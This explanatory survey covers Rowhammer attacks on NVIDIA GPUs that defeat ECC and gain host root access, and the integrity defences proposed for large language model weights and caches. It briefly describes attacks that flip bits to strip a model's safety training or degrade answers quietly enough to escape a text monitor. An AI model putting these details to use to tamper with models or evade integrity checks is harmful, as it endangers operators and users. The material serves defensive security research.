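ECC makes these cards up to 10% slower and uses about 6% of their memory, according to *GPUBreach* (2026). On an A6000, the lost memory is roughly 3 gigabytes, enough for 3 billion 8-bit weights. Two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC switched off by default. When Lin and Qu rented cards for their later study, they did not have permission to switch it on. Hashing every layer with ModelShield added less than 2% to the running time of small networks, though it protects only the weights, while ECC covers everything in the card's memory.

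### How ECC can make an error worse

NVIDIA's ECC, like the usual ECC on servers, corrects one flipped bit and detects two. A smaller code of the same kind, with eight bits numbered 0 to 7, shows why three flips can defeat it. Bits 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold data, and the other four are check bits. The hardware sets the check bits so that the number of 1s is always even and the XOR of the positions of all the 1s is 0.

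If the data are all 0, every check bit is 0 too. The table shows what the hardware finds when it reads the block after different flips.

| Bits flipped | Number of 1s | XOR of their positions | What the hardware does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Even | 0 | Accepts the data | Correct |
| 5 | Odd | 5 | Flips bit 5 back | Correct |
| 3 and 5 | Even | 6 | Reports an error it cannot correct | The program stops |
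| 1, 3 and 5 | Odd | 7 | Flips bit 7 | Four wrong bits and no error |

In the last case, an odd number of 1s looks like a single flip. In binary, positions 1, 3 and 5 are 001, 011 and 101, which combine to 111, or 7. The hardware therefore flips bit 7, which was correct. The result has an even number of 1s, and their positions combine to 0, so it passes as valid data.

NVIDIA has not published its error-correcting code, but Lin and Qu inferred from tests that it protects each 16 bytes of data with one check byte. They observed the same kind of false correction as in the example. Three bits flipped, and the card changed a fourth and counted one corrected error. Eight check bits can guarantee that the code corrects any single flip and detects any double flip for at most 120 bits of data, and 16 bytes contain 128. If the inference is right, some pairs of flips should therefore also cause false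 corrections.

### Three attacks on the host, then GPUThor

With only a few flips per bank, an attacker was unlikely to get two or three in the same 16 bytes. Three attacks in 2026 did not address ECC but showed that a fault in the card's memory can harm more than the card. GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach all corrupted the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can access. An ordinary GPU program could then reach the main computer's memory and gain root access. GDDRHammer and GeForge worked only with the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can access, switched off. GPUBreach worked even with it on.

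GPUThor, released in August 2026, tested whether ECC was safe only because earlier attacks had caused so few bit flips. Those attacks had split their activations equally between the rows beside the target and decoy rows that distract TRR. Lin and Qu found that TRR on these cards seems to act only about once every 72 refresh intervals, and that they could concentrate far more activations near the target without triggering it.

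| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

The figures for GPUThor come from hammering four banks on each card for 24 hours per bank. Its largest claimed increase in bit flips, about 23,500 times, compares its result on an A5000 with GPUHammer's on an A6000. On the A6000, GPUThor caused about 7,200 times as many flips per gigabyte as GPUHammer had originally reported and 151 times as many as GDDRHammer. When Lin and Qu ran GPUHammer on the same rented A5000, GPUThor caused only 143 times as many flips, because that card was much easier to attack. GPUThor's flip rate on the A5000 still came fairly close to the 550,000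 per gigabyte that the best attack on DDR4 had reached.

The number of activations needed to flip a card's weakest cell was again a poor guide to how vulnerable the card was. The A5000 needed 15,800 activations for its first flip, the most of the four cards, yet had by far the most flips. The A4000 needed only 12,400 and had the fewest flips per gigabyte.

Among roughly 189,000 bit flips on the four cards, Lin and Qu found 387 blocks of 16 bytes with two flips and two blocks with three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the blocks with two flips and both of the blocks with three. Although such blocks were rare, an attacker needs only one that is suitable.

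### What happened with ECC switched on

Lin and Qu could enable ECC only on their own A6000. In four of its banks, GPUThor caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that it miscorrected, which silently corrupted data.

Each detected error stopped every program on the card until someone reset it, so a tenant could take a model offline without changing any of its answers. The attack caused about one such error an hour. Lin and Qu estimated that this would mean about 5.5 hours of downtime a day in a cloud, where a reset takes around 18 minutes. The card replaces a damaged row with a spare after each error, but it has eight spares per bank, and the attack used them up within 18 hours.

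Lin and Qu used the silent error to gain root access on the host with ECC and the IOMMU both switched on. With the IOMMU switched off, 26 of the 94 detected errors could also be used for this, because the card took about 10 milliseconds to stop its programs, and they could still use the damaged data during that time.

ECC made the attack much slower. Without it, GPUThor took 1.1 minutes on the A6000 to find a usable flip and take control. With ECC, the search for usable errors took about four days, and the attack that followed took less than two minutes. The demonstration also assumed that the attacker's program had the card to itself, which makes its memory layout easier to predict. NVIDIA's advice to switch ECC on is still sensible, but operators can no longer rely on ECC alone on this card.

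### Which cards remain untested

All four vulnerable cards use GDDR6 and belong to Ampere, an NVIDIA generation from 2020. Lin and Qu also tried GPUThor on 1 gigabyte of memory in each of several other cards and got no flips:

- **Other Ampere cards with GDDR6:** the RTX 3080 Mobile and the A10.
- **The later Ada generation with GDDR6:** several RTX workstation cards, the L4 and the L40.
- **GDDR6X:** the RTX 4090.
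- **HBM2:** the A30, a server card with high-bandwidth memory, which stacks several chips on top of each other.

GPUThor was not tested on GDDR7, HBM3 or HBM3e. The last two are common in the data-centre cards that run the largest models, so its results are little evidence of how vulnerable those systems are. *GPUBreach* notes that NVIDIA's notice listed four GPU generations, up to Blackwell, as possibly affected, although nobody had demonstrated an attack on server cards with HBM2 or HBM3. After Phoenix, the absence of bit flips is only weak evidence that a card is safe. Lin and Qu suggest that the cards that resisted may have a different form of TRR that requires a more sophisticated attack.

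### From the report to the security notice

Lin and Qu reported GPUThor to NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon on 29 April 2026. NVIDIA asked them to keep the attack confidential until 25 August, when the company planned to publish a security notice, so customers were to wait 118 days after the report for official advice. Stronger ECC, PRAC or better protection in the controller would require new hardware, so the notice could not add them to existing cards. Lin and Qu point out that researchers have not yet measured the overhead of many of these defences on GPUs.

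The advice for operators of existing cards is to avoid sharing a GPU between customers, restrict untrusted GPU programs and monitor ECC error counters. A sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal hammering. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a false correction looks the same as a successful one.

### Why root access defeats a software check

GPUThor bypassed both the A6000's TRR and the ECC that its owner could turn on. This strengthens the case for software defences on cards already in use, which won't get a hardware fix. It is weaker evidence against redesigned memory, because neither TRR nor this kind of ECC was built to withstand such an intense, deliberate attack. A chip that reliably prevented bit flips would protect the GPU's page tables as well as the weights.

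GPUThor also undermines software defences, which usually assume that the attacker lacks administrator rights. The attack initially meets this assumption because it starts from an ordinary user's program, but it ends with root access. The attacker can then overwrite the weights directly and stop the checking program.

ModelShield would fail even earlier. Once the attacker controls the page tables, a GPU program can write anywhere in the card's memory. ModelShield stores its unkeyed hashes there too, so the attacker could install new weights with matching hashes, without any exact bit flips. A keyed hash would resist this step if the key were in the host's memory, but root access would expose the key.

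An integrity check can still catch an attacker who only corrupts weights, and it may detect stray bit flips while a more ambitious attacker searches for a useful one. To protect against the complete attack, an operator also has to prevent the attacker from corrupting the GPU's page tables. The software defences that separate users' data in main memory might be adapted for this if NVIDIA's drivers supported them. A checker on another computer would keep working after the attacker took over the host, but its results would be unreliable because the attacker could send it the correct hashes while the GPU ran a different model.

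## Integrity checks for large language models, 2025 to 2026

ModelShield added less than 2% to the running time of networks whose largest layer had at most 2.4 million weights. A large language model has billions of weights and reads nearly all of them for every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. Hashing them that often would take a lot of computation, so designers have looked for ways to protect these models that need less.

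### How few flips it takes

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, ran progressive bit search on eight language models with 125 million to 14 billion 8-bit weights. Perplexity (lower is better) passed 100 in every model after 2 to 18 flips. They also traced three failures to a single bit. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, reran two published attacks. AttentionBreaker searches for the few most damaging flips, and SilentStriker aims for wrong answers in fluent text. The table includes scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%.

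| Model | Bits flipped | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 1 | Perplexity | 25.2 | 2,480 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | Perplexity | 5.2 | 21,800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | Perplexity | 6.1 | 428,000 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10 (AttentionBreaker) | MMLU score | 71.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 160 (SilentStriker) | MMLU score | 70.0% | 37.0% |

SilentStriker raised the last model's perplexity only from 10.9 to 12.3, so a monitor that looks for garbled text would probably miss it.

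Both teams simulated these flips in software. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) lists two attacks on language models that used Rowhammer on a GPU. PrisonBreak (2025) overcomes a model's safety training with at most 25 flips. CacheTrap (2025) flips one bit in the data a model keeps about the current request. There is much less evidence from physical attacks than from simulations, but it includes attacks that steer a model as well as attacks that break it.

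Random bit flips are far less dangerous than targeted ones. Liu and Chen flipped an average of 15.7 million random bits per trial in Qwen2.5-7B, and perplexity passed 100 in only 34 of 1,000 trials. The single bits that broke models belonged to weights that multiply unusually large activations (the numbers that pass between layers). In one layer of OPT-125M, for example, one activation reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. Changing a weight that multiplies the 6 does about 30 times as much harm as making the same change to a weight that multiplies 0.2.

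### What a full check costs at this size

An image classifier applies most of its weights at many places in a picture, so reading them takes up little of its time. A language model that generates text for one user applies each weight once per token, then has to read it again for the next. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights occupies 70 gigabytes. If its hardware reads 3.5 terabytes per second, one pass takes

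70 GB / (3,500 GB/s) = 0.02 s,

or 20 milliseconds. Generating a token takes about as long, because it also needs one pass over the weights. A separate check at every token therefore doubles the time per token. The table shows how much less frequent checks save, and how much text the server could send out before a check finds the damage.

| When the program checks | Added time | Unchecked tokens, one user | Unchecked tokens, 32 users |
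|---|---|---|---|
| At every token, before release | 100% | None | None |
| Every 100 tokens | 1% | Up to 100 | Up to 3,200 |
| Every 30 seconds | 0.07% | About 1,500 | About 48,000 |
| Every 5 minutes | 0.007% | About 15,000 | About 480,000 |
| Only when the model loads | None later | No limit | No limit |

The last column assumes that one pass over the weights serves all 32 users, so each still gets a token every 20 milliseconds. If answers are 300 tokens long and checks run every 30 seconds, about 160 wrong answers could go out between checks.

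A server can avoid this by holding text back until it passes a check. Releasing text in blocks of 100 tokens, for example, keeps the overhead at 1% but delays the text by up to two seconds. The delay would annoy people who like to watch an answer appear, but would hardly matter to a program that waits for the whole answer.

These figures assume that the check runs as fast as the memory can deliver data. Liu and Chen timed a slower check, which they adapted from RADAR's checksum to run on an NVIDIA H200 data-centre GPU before each matrix multiplication. With eight requests at a time, it added 123% to the time per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 131% for Mistral-Nemo.

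The match with the predicted doubling is largely a coincidence. The check took about 44 milliseconds for Qwen2.5-7B's 6.5 gigabytes, or roughly 150 gigabytes per second. At 3.5 terabytes per second, it would have taken 2 milliseconds and added about 5%, because token generation in this test was also much slower than the memory allows. At the measured speed, one check of a 70-gigabyte model would take almost half a second. Running it every 100 tokens would add 23%, and running it every 30 seconds would add about 1.6%.

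The same check added less than 5% to the time for reading a prompt, because one pass over the weights processes thousands of prompt tokens. A service that summarises long documents can therefore run more checks for the same relative slowdown than one that writes long answers.

RADAR's remedy of setting damaged groups of weights to zero did not carry over to language models. In these tests, all eight models still exceeded a perplexity of 100 within 100 flips. An attacker who knew the secret key could also reproduce each single-bit failure by adding a second flip in the same group to cancel the change in the checksum.

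### Hashing on the GPU

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, by researchers at Intel Labs, proposes hashing models of more than 100 gigabytes on the GPU that runs them. According to the researchers, hashing a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor and seconds on a GPU.

A GPU is plausibly faster than a processor at hashing, because its memory typically delivers 1,000 gigabytes per second or more, compared with about 100 for a processor's. But the gain may be smaller than they suggest. They also estimate that a processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, which implies 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes per second, or about 36 to 72 seconds for a 100-gigabyte model. Copying that model from main memory to the GPU over a fast PCIe 5.0 connection takes about three seconds, however quickly the GPU hashes,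 though a model that runs on the GPU has to be copied there anyway.

If a model doesn't fit in GPU memory, the program hashes one chunk at a time and combines the results in a hash tree. After an update, it needs to rehash only the parts that changed.

The researchers argue that checking and running a model on the same device closes the gap between the check and the run. Their sample PyTorch loader leaves that gap open because it reads and hashes the model file, then opens the file again to load the model, so a change between the two reads would go unnoticed. They also describe a command that monitors a running model, at 30-second intervals in their example. To detect Rowhammer attacks, such a command would have to hash the weights in GPU memory, since the file on disk stays intact.

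Hashing only detects damage, so the operator still needs a clean copy to repair it. Reloading 70 gigabytes from main memory over PCIe 5.0 takes at least 2.2 seconds. If each layer has its own hash, the program can replace just the damaged layer, which takes about 27 milliseconds in a model with 80 equal layers.

### Rotating weights to blunt a flip

Rotated Robustness, the defence that Liu and Chen propose, does not look for flips. It spreads each large activation over many weights, so that no single weight matters as much. Let X be the activations that enter a layer, W its weights and Q a rotation, a matrix for which Q × Qᵀ gives the identity. Then

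X × W = (X × Q) × (Qᵀ × W).

The operator computes Qᵀ × W once, before deployment, and stores the result in place of the original weights. At run time, the program rotates only the activations. The output stays the same except for small rounding errors.

Suppose a flip changes a weight by 1.28, which is 128 steps with a scale factor of 0.01. If the weight multiplies an activation of 6, the result is off by 7.68. A rotation that spreads this activation evenly over 512 channels leaves 6/√512, or about 0.27, in each. The same flip then causes an error of about 0.34.

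The operator first runs sample text through the model to find the largest activations, and the rotation mixes those most thoroughly. The method needs no retraining. In PyTorch tests on the H200, it increased the time for reading a prompt by 5% to 14%, the time per token by 0.5% to 10% and storage by less than 0.6%.

Liu and Chen ran progressive bit search again on each protected model, using the rotated weights and their gradients. Six of the eight models stayed below a perplexity of 100 through all 100 flips. OPT-125M lasted 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B lasted 99. This is a better test than many earlier defences were given, because the attacker searched the model as the operator would deploy it.

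Much of the benefit comes from rotation in general. QuaRot, an earlier method that rotates models to make them easier to compress, did about as well as the new method on the five largest models, though it slowed prompt processing more. The new method resisted more bit flips than QuaRot only on the three smallest models, where QuaRot lasted 40, 43 and 80 flips.

The two researchers also calculated that an attacker would have to change between 1,906 and 12,197 bits to recreate three known single-bit failures in the rotated weights. They point out that some other attack might need fewer.

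The rotation protects only the 8-bit weights of the large matrices. It leaves the scale factors exposed, along with the normalisation weights that CoarseHammer targets. Rotating normalisation weights directly would change what the layer computes, so they need a separate defence. The method also does not alert the operator to an attack. The tests measured general damage to the model, but not whether a backdoor or a jailbreak still works after rotation.

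### Hashing the shared cache of past tokens

A language model's key-value cache stores intermediate results for every token the model has read. Many requests to one service begin with the same instructions, so vLLM, the serving program that uses the machinery JITterFlip attacked, computes the cache for this shared beginning once and uses the same copy for every matching request. One bit flip in that shared copy can affect many users, and hashing the weights would not detect it.

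Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated 2,400 single-bit flips in this shared cache with Qwen3-8B, which stores each cached number in 16 bits. Depending on the bit, 20% to 92% of the requests that used the damaged copy produced different text. A flip in the top exponent bit usually led to gibberish, but for 13 of the 16 bit positions the text almost always stayed coherent. In one such case, the model named oxygen instead of helium as an example of an atom. In further tests, the damage did not fade over 100 later requests, and requests with a different beginning were unaffected.

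A bit flip that changes a model's text does not necessarily make the text worse. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped bits in the caches of three models, and the models' scores on a multiple-choice science test fell by less than one percentage point. The cache may therefore be a poor target for an attacker who cannot choose which bit to flip.

Yamamoto and Matsuura propose a defence that adds about 100 lines of code to vLLM. When a cache block is complete, the program computes its SHA-256 hash on the CPU. It hashes the block again before any new request uses it. If the hashes differ, the program discards the block and recomputes it from the weights. The check caught all 120 simulated bit flips with no false alarms.

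The check did not measurably slow vLLM, but the test was easy. It ran one request at a time on a workstation whose processor and GPU share memory. The prompts' shared beginning filled only six blocks, about 14 megabytes. Hashing them takes 5 to 10 milliseconds at the processor speeds that the Intel Labs estimate implies, while generating an answer took up to nine seconds. A shared beginning of 1,000 tokens would fill about 146 megabytes and take 50 to 100 milliseconds to hash per request. On a separate graphics card, the data would also have to cross the PCIe connection before the processor could hash it.

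The gap between check and use is also longer than in ModelShield. The program checks a block when a request starts, but the model reads the block again for every token of the answer. If a bit flips halfway through a long answer, the program doesn't detect it until another request needs the same block. Hashing on the GPU would narrow the gap between the check and the first read.

Reloading a clean copy of the weights after a bit flip doesn't repair the cache, which may still contain results that the damaged weights produced. Those results would pass a hash check, because the program computed their hashes after the damage. The program should therefore discard everything it has cached since the weights last passed a check.

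Yamamoto and Matsuura offered their patch to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026. The maintainers declined it because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments. They had some reason, since nobody has shown that Rowhammer can hit a chosen block of the shared cache. But the refusal weakens the claim that software defences can go straight into popular frameworks. The patch was short and worked in vLLM, but operators who want it still have to add it themselves.

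### Checksums on matrix products

Huang and colleagues study accidental errors in scientific computing, and one of their remedies checks the matrix multiplication. The program adds up the activations of all tokens, multiplies the sum by the weights and compares the result with the sum of the outputs. The two should agree, apart from rounding.

If two tokens have activations (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a column of weights is (6, 8), the outputs are 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 and 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, which add up to 72. The summed activations, (4, 6), give the same total, 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72.

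| Case | Outputs | Sum of outputs | Expected sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 22, 50 | 72 | 72 | Pass |
| The processor gets the first output wrong | 86, 50 | 136 | 72 | Error found |
| A flip in memory changes the weight 6 to 70 | 86, 242 | 328 | 328 | Pass |

In the last case, both sides of the comparison use the damaged weight, so they agree. The check finds errors in the calculation but misses a lasting flip in the stored weights, which is the kind Rowhammer causes.

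A small change would fix this. Before deployment, the program could add up each row of the weight matrix and store the totals. Suppose the matrix has another column with the weights 5 and 7, so the row totals are 5 + 6 = 11 and 7 + 8 = 15. For the token with activations (1, 2), the two outputs should add up to 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41. After the flip, the outputs are 19 and 86, which add up to 105 instead of 41.

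This version would not need a second pass over the weights, because it uses only the stored totals and the outputs the model already computes. That would avoid most of the overhead in the 70-gigabyte example. It would miss two opposite flips in the same row, and it has to tolerate rounding errors, so small changes could also go undetected. An operator could combine it with a slower hash of all the weights every few minutes.

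Huang and colleagues reduce the overhead by checking only layers whose output has no more numbers than their input, because errors in those layers did more harm. In tests on three models with PyTorch and Hugging Face's Transformers library, this prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss while covering less than a third of the matrix arithmetic. They estimated the overhead from the amount of arithmetic rather than timing it. The estimate is too low when a model generates text for a single user, because with only one token to add up, the check repeats the whole multiplication in each layer it covers.

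### Repairing weights with hidden parity

SANAI, the design by Rahaman and colleagues, repairs flipped weights without a clean copy. It stores error-correcting bits inside the model itself. For language models, it works as follows:

1. A program estimates which layers suffer most from flips and selects them for protection.
2. It takes the top four bits of each weight in those layers and groups them, 12 weights at a time, into blocks of 48 bits. To resist targeted attacks, a secret key determines which weights share a block.
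3. It computes error-correcting bits for each block, enough to repair up to 12 wrong bits.
4. It hides these bits in the lowest bits of weights in the less sensitive layers, where small changes do little harm. Reading them correctly also requires the key.

An attacker must put at least 13 errors into one block to defeat this code, and each block contains only 12 sign bits, so flipping sign bits alone can never defeat it. On Qwen2-0.5B, an attacker who knew the layout needed about 600 flips to do as much damage as 26 flips did without SANAI. With a secret layout, SANAI repaired the model after every attack of up to 1,300 flips.

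SANAI restored the original scores of four models with up to 8 billion weights after simulated AttentionBreaker and SilentStriker attacks. It was less effective against random errors. When 6% of the bits in the protected layers were wrong, Qwen2.5-7B kept its normal perplexity, but its MMLU score fell from 77.9% to 51.9%. That error rate is about 100 times the density of weak cells in the worst module from 2014.

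The results also depend on which bits the attacker can reach. In most tests, errors occurred only in the protected layers, not in those hiding the correction bits. Rahaman and colleagues consider this realistic for Rowhammer, but an attacker who can choose rows could also target the layers with the correction bits. These bits fit into the other layers only if SANAI protects no more than about 48% of the model, and 4-bit weights have too little room for them. In a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on ImageNet, SANAI repaired every damaged block under its protection, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because the attack had also hit the 90% of weights that SANAI did not protect.

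A protected model runs unchanged in ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running trained networks. It needs no special operations there, so a separate program presumably has to do the repairs. If that program ran at every token, it would have to reread the protected weights and the correction bits, as a hash would, and then decode them. Rahaman and colleagues also designed a small circuit that checks weights on their way into the processor. It adds 0.41% to the area of a small test accelerator and causes no delay, but it only detects errors and needs new hardware.

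### Checking data as they enter the chip

*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole check into such a circuit. The circuit sits between the memory and the arithmetic units of an accelerator, a chip built to run neural networks, and checks weights, activations and the key-value cache as they stream in. The data carry short check values in their lowest bits, roughly one for every 256 bytes, and each value also depends on earlier data. Arithmetic on activations or cached data can start once their check value matches, but arithmetic on weights usually has to wait until at least the next check value matches too. The results stay on the chip until the circuit has fully verified the data they depend on, and it discards them if a check fails.

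SILK therefore needs no second pass over the weights and leaves no gap between checking the weights and using them. In simulations of the circuit, reading the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B took 0.41% longer with SILK and 1.95% longer with a similar design that stores its check values separately. Hiding the check values in 4-bit weights raised perplexity by less than 0.4% on average.

These results come from a much slower device than a data-centre GPU. The test read 4 bytes per clock cycle, or 2.4 gigabytes per second at the 600 megahertz that Qi and colleagues use for their area estimates. A GPU that reads 3.5 terabytes per second is almost 1,500 times as fast. The circuit and its buffers are also a quarter of the size of the small accelerator they protect. SILK needs a new accelerator, though not new DRAM, so it can't protect existing cards.

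The table sets out what each method does about a flip and where its designers tested it.

| Method | What it covers | Effect | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-based verification | The model file at loading | Detects | PyTorch extension for Intel GPUs |
| Rotated Robustness | 8-bit weights of the large matrices | Blunts | PyTorch on an H200 |
| Cache hashes | The shared cache | Detects, then recomputes | vLLM |
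| Selective checksums | Calculations in some layers | Detects | PyTorch and Transformers |
| SANAI | Top bits of the most sensitive layers | Repairs | Simulated faults; protected models also run in ONNX Runtime |
| SILK | Weights, activations and cache | Detects and withholds the result | Circuit simulation |

Only the cache check ran inside a program that operators use to serve many people at once.

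### Tampering by other routes

Rowhammer is only one way to change a model in memory. In *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, Lyngaas (2026) reported for CNN on new research into attacks on the hardware behind major AI models. The Intel Labs researchers list several other ways to do this, including software bugs that let a program overwrite GPU memory, malicious devices that write to that memory directly, and changes to the model while it loads.

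A hash depends only on the data, so it can reveal a change however the attacker made it. But checks designed for Rowhammer often rely on the attacker having little control over what gets written. Guo and colleagues left out a secret key because Rowhammer can hardly write a chosen value over a stored hash. An attacker who can write freely to GPU memory can replace both the weights and the hash.

| What the attacker does | Hash of the file at loading | Unkeyed hash stored beside the weights | Keyed hash, with the key out of reach |
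|---|---|---|---|
| Alters the file before loading | Caught, if the reference hash is genuine | Missed, if the hash comes from the altered file | Missed, if the hash comes from the altered file |
| Flips bits in memory with Rowhammer | Missed | Almost always caught | Almost always caught |
| Writes freely to GPU memory | Missed | Missed, if the attacker also writes a new hash | Almost always caught |
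| Gains administrator rights | Missed | Missed | Missed, if the attacker stops the check or obtains the key |

The cache check keeps its hashes in main memory and the cache in GPU memory, so on a separate graphics card, an attacker who can write only to the card cannot change both. Rotated Robustness offers no protection against an attacker who can write whole weights, because such an attacker doesn't depend on single flips. SANAI could not repair a largely overwritten model, though an attacker without the key would struggle to produce matching correction bits.

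SILK covers the most attack routes because Qi and colleagues assume that an attacker controls everything outside the chip, including the memory and any device that can write to it. It still accepts a harmful model if the operator's own tools prepared and signed it. Software can detect some of the same attacks on existing machines if the operator compares the model file with a trusted reference hash at loading, then keeps checking the copy in GPU memory with a key stored elsewhere.
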